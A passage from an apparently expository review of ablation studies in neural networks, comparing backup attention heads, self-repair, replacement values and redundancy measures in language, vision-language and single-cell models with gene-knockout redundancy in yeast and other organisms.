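Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal output. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had helped keep it up. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, probably because other heads adjusted in turn. This kind of experiment is still missing for MyoD and Myf5.

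When Gong and colleagues held fixed the eight heads with the highest growth scores, the margin fell by a larger amount, 0.90. But a large drop doesn't prove that the heads are the backups, because holding fixed eight other heads, chosen for how closely their activity tracked the name movers', lowered the margin by 1.97. As a stricter test, the researchers removed the name movers along with each set of eight and compared the margins with those after removing the known backups. Among the selection methods, the growth score and a variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them came closest, tied at an average difference of 0.99. Random sets of eight were not much worse, with an average difference of 1.24.

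GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented list of backups, so the evidence from other models is less direct. Gong and colleagues tested eight of them on continuing a repeated sequence. In each model, removing the main heads for the task plus ten heads chosen by growth score did more damage than removing the main heads plus ten random ones. But in three of the eight, choosing the heads with the largest separate effects in the intact model did more damage than using the growth score. Averaged over model families, one of the intact-model methods that had failed to find the backups in GPT-2 small did slightly better than the growth score. The growth score also requires a list of the main heads, so it can't help a researcher who doesn't yet know which heads those are.

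### Vision-language models and a model of single cells

How much a model depends on particular heads also varies with the model and the question. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied five models that take images and text. They showed the models pictures, such as one of a blue strawberry, and asked either what color this strawberry is or what color a strawberry usually is. They used only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, in this case "blue" and "red".

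Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a marked influence on which answer the model gave. Lietzow and colleagues set to zero all the heads that promoted the answer the question called for, and counted how often the answer switched:

| Model | Switched when asked about the usual color | Switched when asked about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
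| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

These models need the heads to answer from memory when the picture disagrees, and no other component fully replaces them. With the heads removed, Qwen-VL 7B still gave the remembered answer for nearly a third of the pictures, and PaliGemma 3B for about 4%. Lietzow and colleagues list the degree of redundancy among the properties that differ between model families.

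A null result for a group of heads depends partly on how the researchers chose the group, so the low figures in the last column don't show that the heads have nothing to do with seeing color. The researchers chose these heads by changing the question and keeping the picture the same. When they chose heads by changing the picture instead, removing those heads switched between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture, depending on the model.

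In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from Geneformer, which has the same kind of architecture as a language model but takes lists of genes active in a cell instead of text. The features are patterns in the model's internal activity that a second network had picked out, and many of them correspond to a process in the cell, such as cell division. Kendiukhov removed one, two or three features at a time from an early layer and measured how the features in a late layer changed.

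Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features the ratio was 0.59, based on eight groups of three. Only seven of 5,000 effects on later features were larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and that the redundancy deepens as more features are involved.

This is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 small, where joint removal did 1.9 times the expected damage. Two features that backed each other up would give a ratio of actual to expected damage above 1. A ratio below 1 suggests that their effects overlap, like those of two yeast genes in the same pathway. Kendiukhov's "redundancy" is therefore not the kind that hides the effect of a single removal.

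The ratios may also be partly a product of Kendiukhov's effect measure, Cohen's d, which is an average change divided by its spread. Suppose two features have equal effects that add up and vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average change but increases the spread only by a factor of √2, so d also grows by √2 and the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the spread in the formula is that of the changes themselves, features with no overlap could produce nearly the same ratios.

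## Which lessons carry over from genes to network components

Researchers who ablate parts of neural networks took the method, and sometimes the vocabulary, from biology. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives "knockout" as another name for ablation. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the word "ablation" for technical systems, where engineers remove a module to see how much it adds to performance. Researchers inspired by neuroscience use ablation to learn how a network works internally.

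Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a small network that steers a robot as it guides a metal loop along a bent wire. They divided one layer into ten groups of neurons and removed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movements in a consistent direction, but none destroyed its ability to make a particular movement. They concluded that the network, like a brain, has localized functions and resists damage. But they had trained it with dropout, which switched off about a fifth of the neurons at random during training, so the network had already learned to cope with losing more than a tenth of a layer.

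In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) wanted neuroscience and machine learning to share methods. But they warned that brains and artificial networks work by different mechanisms, so a method that suits one may not suit the other.

### Untested conditions and the choice of prompts

A network component may matter only for prompts that nobody has tried, just as a yeast gene may matter only in an untested growth medium. Barrett and colleagues describe ablations in image classifiers where a neuron's preference for one class was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell without it. Other researchers measured accuracy class by class and found that some selective neurons were critical for a single class, a loss hidden by averaging over all classes, although many were still unimportant.

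Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested a circuit on new prompts. They studied animacy, roughly the difference between a person who can act and a thing that cannot. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing. In each of four models they found a set of connections between components that was enough to recover at least 85% of the model's change in preference between such sentences. They then kept only this circuit working normally and changed the sentences, the possible answers (names in place of common nouns), or both:

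| Model | Circuit, new sentences | Circuit, new answers | Circuit, both new | Full model, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

The full models could still do the task when both had changed, so they must have used connections that had looked unnecessary. Trying more prompts also has the same drawback as testing yeast on more growth media, because with enough prompts almost any component will seem to matter for at least one of them.

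### Weak assays and the choice of metric

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, zeroed nine heads in the early layers of Pythia 1B, a language model, and scored its next-token predictions at 2,000 places in ordinary text. The three measures gave very different impressions:

| Measure | Intact model | Nine heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 |
| Correct token ranked first | 27.9% | 21.1% |
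| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over the examples. It rose by only 0.05, which a researcher might take for a null result, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.00. Xu attributes this to later components rebuilding much of what the heads had supplied.

The numbers have a simpler explanation. For a single token,

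loss = log(Σ e^logit) − logit of the correct token

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the last term falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. So nearly all of the drop was shared with the other tokens the model favored, and a shared drop doesn't change the probabilities. No later component had to repair anything.

The fall in accuracy is better evidence of damage than the loss, since the model missed about 136 more tokens. The damage may not have shown up in the loss because the intact model was often confidently wrong on these examples. An ablation that makes a model less confident lowers the loss where it was wrong and raises it where it was right. Zeroing random groups of nine heads lowered the loss by 0.24 on average, which is consistent with this. The margin between two answers, which Wang and colleagues used for the name movers,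 is a safer measure than a single logit because any shift shared by both answers cancels out.

A geneticist would not look for growth genes in a medium where the wild type barely grows, and an ablation study also needs an intact model that can do the task. Xu tested OLMo 1B on continuing repeated sequences and found that zeroing five heads in the first layer raised the loss slightly more than zeroing all 16. The intact model ranked the correct token first only 1% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the five heads form a compact circuit for the task.

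A component's apparent function is a poor guide to whether the model needs it, just as a gene's activity in yeast is a poor guide to whether the cell needs the gene. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads of Geneformer by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating the top 50 lowered the model's score for predicting the effects of disrupting genes from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be chance. Ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. Xu found that during training, heads that attend to the first token mattered about two billion tokens before their attention pattern formed, while some heads with a sharp attention pattern had no measurable effect.

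### What replaces the lost part

Ablating a neuron requires choosing a value to replace its activity, a choice with no exact equivalent in a gene deletion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while substituting their activity from other capital questions changed it by about 0%.

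The neurons were almost equally active on every question, with a typical activity of 2.53 that usually differed from the average by only 0.12. Like the head in Nanda's example that always adds 100, they supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, which zeroing removed but resampling kept. Similarly, deleting a gene for part of the ribosome slows growth in many media, but this doesn't show that the gene has anything to do with a particular nutrient.

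Yavuz's group of neurons passed the usual checks. Zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, the effects of the chosen neurons added up almost perfectly, and the group had the same effect on reworded questions. Only resampling exposed the problem. On a harder task, described below, resampling from other questions did about as much damage as zeroing, so those neurons did respond to what the question was about.

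Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on one scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the fact asserted. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activity on the two statements, and Δ its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the original. They then set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activity, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model has read, and at λ = −1 it has the activity belonging to the other statement. Suppose the activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, setting the activity to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, so zero ablation reverses the signal and doubles it. For a neuron whose activities are 1 and −1, zero ablation corresponds to λ = 0 and only removes the signal.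 A geneticist would not expect the same procedure to delete one gene and turn another into its opposite.

### Paralogues and similar heads

Similar attention heads may cover for one another, as similar genes do. But heads become similar through training, not descent from a common ancestor, so a researcher can't date a duplication or argue that an old pair must have survived for a reason. Researchers can still measure how similar heads are. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers are more distinctive than those in the early and late layers. If similar heads back each other up, ablating one head at a time should miss more of what heads do in the early and late layers, though even among yeast genes, similarity only roughly predicts which ones back each other up.

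Researchers can also look for related heads in the weights, much as geneticists look for paralogues in a sequence. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the name-mover study) grouped heads into communities by measuring how closely the directions one component writes match those another reads, without running the model on any text. One community contained two of the three name movers and all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ablating this community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. The community is therefore necessary for most of that copying, but its members need not back each other up, because losing a single indispensable head could do the same damage.

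Networks can develop redundancy without anyone designing it in. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes five small transformers, each trained separately to look up values in a list. All five developed at least two components that carried the same information.

Researchers disagree about which results count as redundancy, though. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a constructed network of 24 components, including three pairs in which either member is enough. Removing both members of such a pair does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) calls the opposite result redundancy. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, removing a set of heads and a set of neurons together did about 24% less damage than the sum from removing each set alone.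 The paper warns that this finding rests on one measurement that nobody has repeated.

In Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, the joint effect was also smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This can happen simply because the first ablation has already ruined the answer, leaving little for the second to damage. Before comparing two claims of redundancy, a reader has to check whether the joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum.

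### Transcriptional adaptation and self-repair

In transcriptional adaptation, faulty messenger RNA triggers an increase in the activity of other genes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in neural networks is not a response of this kind, because the later components were already opposing the ablated one and the ablation only ends this opposition.

They measured how much a later neuron contributes to a model's judgment that a statement is true or false, and called this E. The contribution followed a straight line:

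E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated neuron, and γ is the strength of the connection from the ablated neuron to the later one. If γ is negative, the later neuron works against the earlier one and appears to compensate as λ falls. If a neuron switched on only after a failure, its activity would instead stay flat and then jump.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 neurons and similar units tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted measurements at values between them fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule. The weights predicted the strength of the connections only roughly.

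An ablation doesn't change any weights, so it is unsurprising that the capacity to compensate was there beforehand. The straight line is more informative, and it fits the earlier finding that halving the name movers' output produced about half of the backups' response. But the line holds only for λ between −1 and 1, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one task and from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their output favors or suppresses words related to truth.

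MyoD's apparent repression of Myf5 is a closer biological match. The nearest equivalent of transcriptional adaptation in a network is an effect of the ablation method, such as the damage from zeroing a constant signal. Comparing zero ablation with resampling separates the loss of information from the effect of an unusual value, much as the promoter deletions in zebrafish separated the loss of a protein from the effects of faulty RNA.

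### New mutations and retraining

A yeast strain made sick by a gene deletion can recover over many generations as mutations change its remaining genes. Running an ablated network does not change it, so it can recover only if further training changes the remaining weights.

Kadem and Zheng describe a related procedure in a translation model with 48 heads. Researchers ablated each head and found that 17 of the ablations substantially reduced translation quality. They then removed the heads with the smallest effects, measuring the others again after each removal in case one had become more important. The final model kept 21% of its attention parameters. Measuring again detects compensation by weights that haven't changed. If engineers also train the model between removals, the surviving heads may learn new functions, and the pruned model, like a recovered yeast strain, becomes poor evidence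 about the original. These changes are easier to trace than in yeast, because a researcher with a saved copy of the original can list every weight that changed.

### Several groups of neurons with the same effect

The AI company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz asked whether such a group is the only one that can change an answer, and how many of its neurons are necessary.

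The test questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activity they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activity of random neurons never had this effect.

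Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of the 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Across the three models, such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had been less sure (a margin below 4), but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

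Disturbing either subset alone changes the answer, so the subsets are not backups for each other, and each resembles C in the device rather than A or B. If a model barely prefers "Scar", many different small disturbances will change its answer. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the model stores the answer in these particular neurons, but it doesn't show that the model has two ways of finding the answer.

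There is also evidence that networks contain different circuits that could stand in for one another. Yavuz cites work on small networks in which several different circuits each reproduced the same behavior. Other researchers found structurally different circuits for one task in a large language model, including a very small circuit in which no single connection was indispensable.

### A search that found no backup

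Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup of their animacy circuits. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the normal change in preference in all four models. Ablating other sets of 20 high-ranking connections left at least 58%.

Punzo and colleagues then excluded each model's whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for another. The best circuit they found recovered less than 0.05% of the change. When they excluded only the top 20 connections, the best circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. They concluded that the models had no strong, compact backup, but noted that their search could miss one that was spread over many connections or that appeared only with a different measure or set of sentences.

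Two features of the test make a backup hard to detect. First, the ablated connections carried the signal from the opposite sentence (λ = −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale) instead of no signal, so a backup would have to outweigh a wrong signal as well as replace the missing one. Second, the highest-ranked connections included the one that carries the input into the first MLP layer, and later components seem to depend on what that layer does with the verb. Removing that connection is like removing C from the device, which makes it impossible to tell whether B was a backup for A. A search for backups of the later steps would have to leave the early steps working.

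### Where the comparison fails

An ablated network is an exact copy of the original except for the ablation, so network researchers avoid the stray mutations, leftover copies of the gene and strain differences between laboratories that geneticists have to worry about. They can also run both versions on the same prompt and undo the change afterward. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers can record every unit, read every connection and know everything the network saw in training. A little measurement error remains. When Yavuz repeated some interventions with a different batch size in a low-precision number format, the results differed by up to 0.5 logits.

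Exhaustive tests are also easier in neural networks. A computer could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of heads in GPT-2 small, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10^43 possible subsets of its 144 heads. Towlson and Barabási (2019) applied the idea of synthetic lethality to a real nervous system, treating it much like an artificial network. Their paper, *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate how removing neurons would affect control of its muscles. Among 38,781 pairs, they found 57 in which neither neuron mattered alone but losing both reduced control. These are predictions from the wiring alone, and a living worm may compensate in ways the diagram doesn't capture.

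An ablation can also give later layers values that never occurred in training. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that zeroing may cause disruptions that don't occur naturally in the model. A large effect may then mean only that later layers handle unfamiliar input badly, much as a morpholino can harm an embryo by acting on the wrong target. The effect can also be misleadingly small if the unfamiliar input happens to push the model toward the right answer.

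Unlike a cell, a network doesn't grow, regulate its supplies or repair itself over hours. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so only later components can respond to an ablation, whereas a cell's response can begin almost anywhere. Kendiukhov also mentions that cells often respond only when several signals arrive together, while Geneformer's features showed no sign of this. This last contrast is uncertain because the effect measure behind it has problems.

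Training without dropout doesn't select networks for surviving deletions, and it can leave them with parts that raise the loss on some texts. When Xu zeroed 22 heads in OLMoE, a model that sends each word through only some of its parts, the loss fell by 0.65 on one group of texts and by 1.25 on the rest. By contrast, the yeast researchers who could detect differences of 0.5% found no deletion that helped.

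### Claims that a capacity is localized or spread out

Researchers often conclude from ablations that a capacity is localized in a few components or spread across many. Lietzow and colleagues show how much that conclusion can depend on the model. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers about an object's usual color, but for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any one of these heads alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and ablating one head had 60.3% of the effect of ablating the whole group.

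Yet single ablations in these models lowered the remembered answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even when the answer stayed the same. Each head contributed a little, and the answer changed only when enough heads were removed. Someone who counted only changed answers could mistake these heads for backups for one another.

| Ablation | What an effect supports | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
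| One component | The task depends on it, with these prompts and this replacement value | It does nothing, another component covers for it, or the measure missed a small effect |
| Several together | The task depends on at least one of them, or on a function they share | The group is idle for these prompts, or the backup lies outside it |
| One after another has gone | The component matters in the damaged network | It plays no part in the task, or a third component covers for both |

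A large effect from ablating one component doesn't show that the capacity is located there, because the component may supply something general, as Yavuz's 12 neurons did. The case for localization is stronger if resampling also does damage, if ablating other groups of the same size does much less, and if the model's other abilities survive. Punzo and colleagues found that other groups of the same size mattered much less than their 20 connections, but the circuits failed when both the sentences and the answers changed, so the results support at most a localized mechanism for one form of the task.

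If ablating any one component has only a small effect, the capacity may be spread across many components, or it may depend on a few that have backups, as would happen with three name movers and eight backups. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to ablate groups of components. If the joint damage is close to the sum of the damage from each ablation alone, many components are contributing independently. If it is much larger, some were compensating for others, and ablating the candidates one at a time after the main components are gone can identify which.
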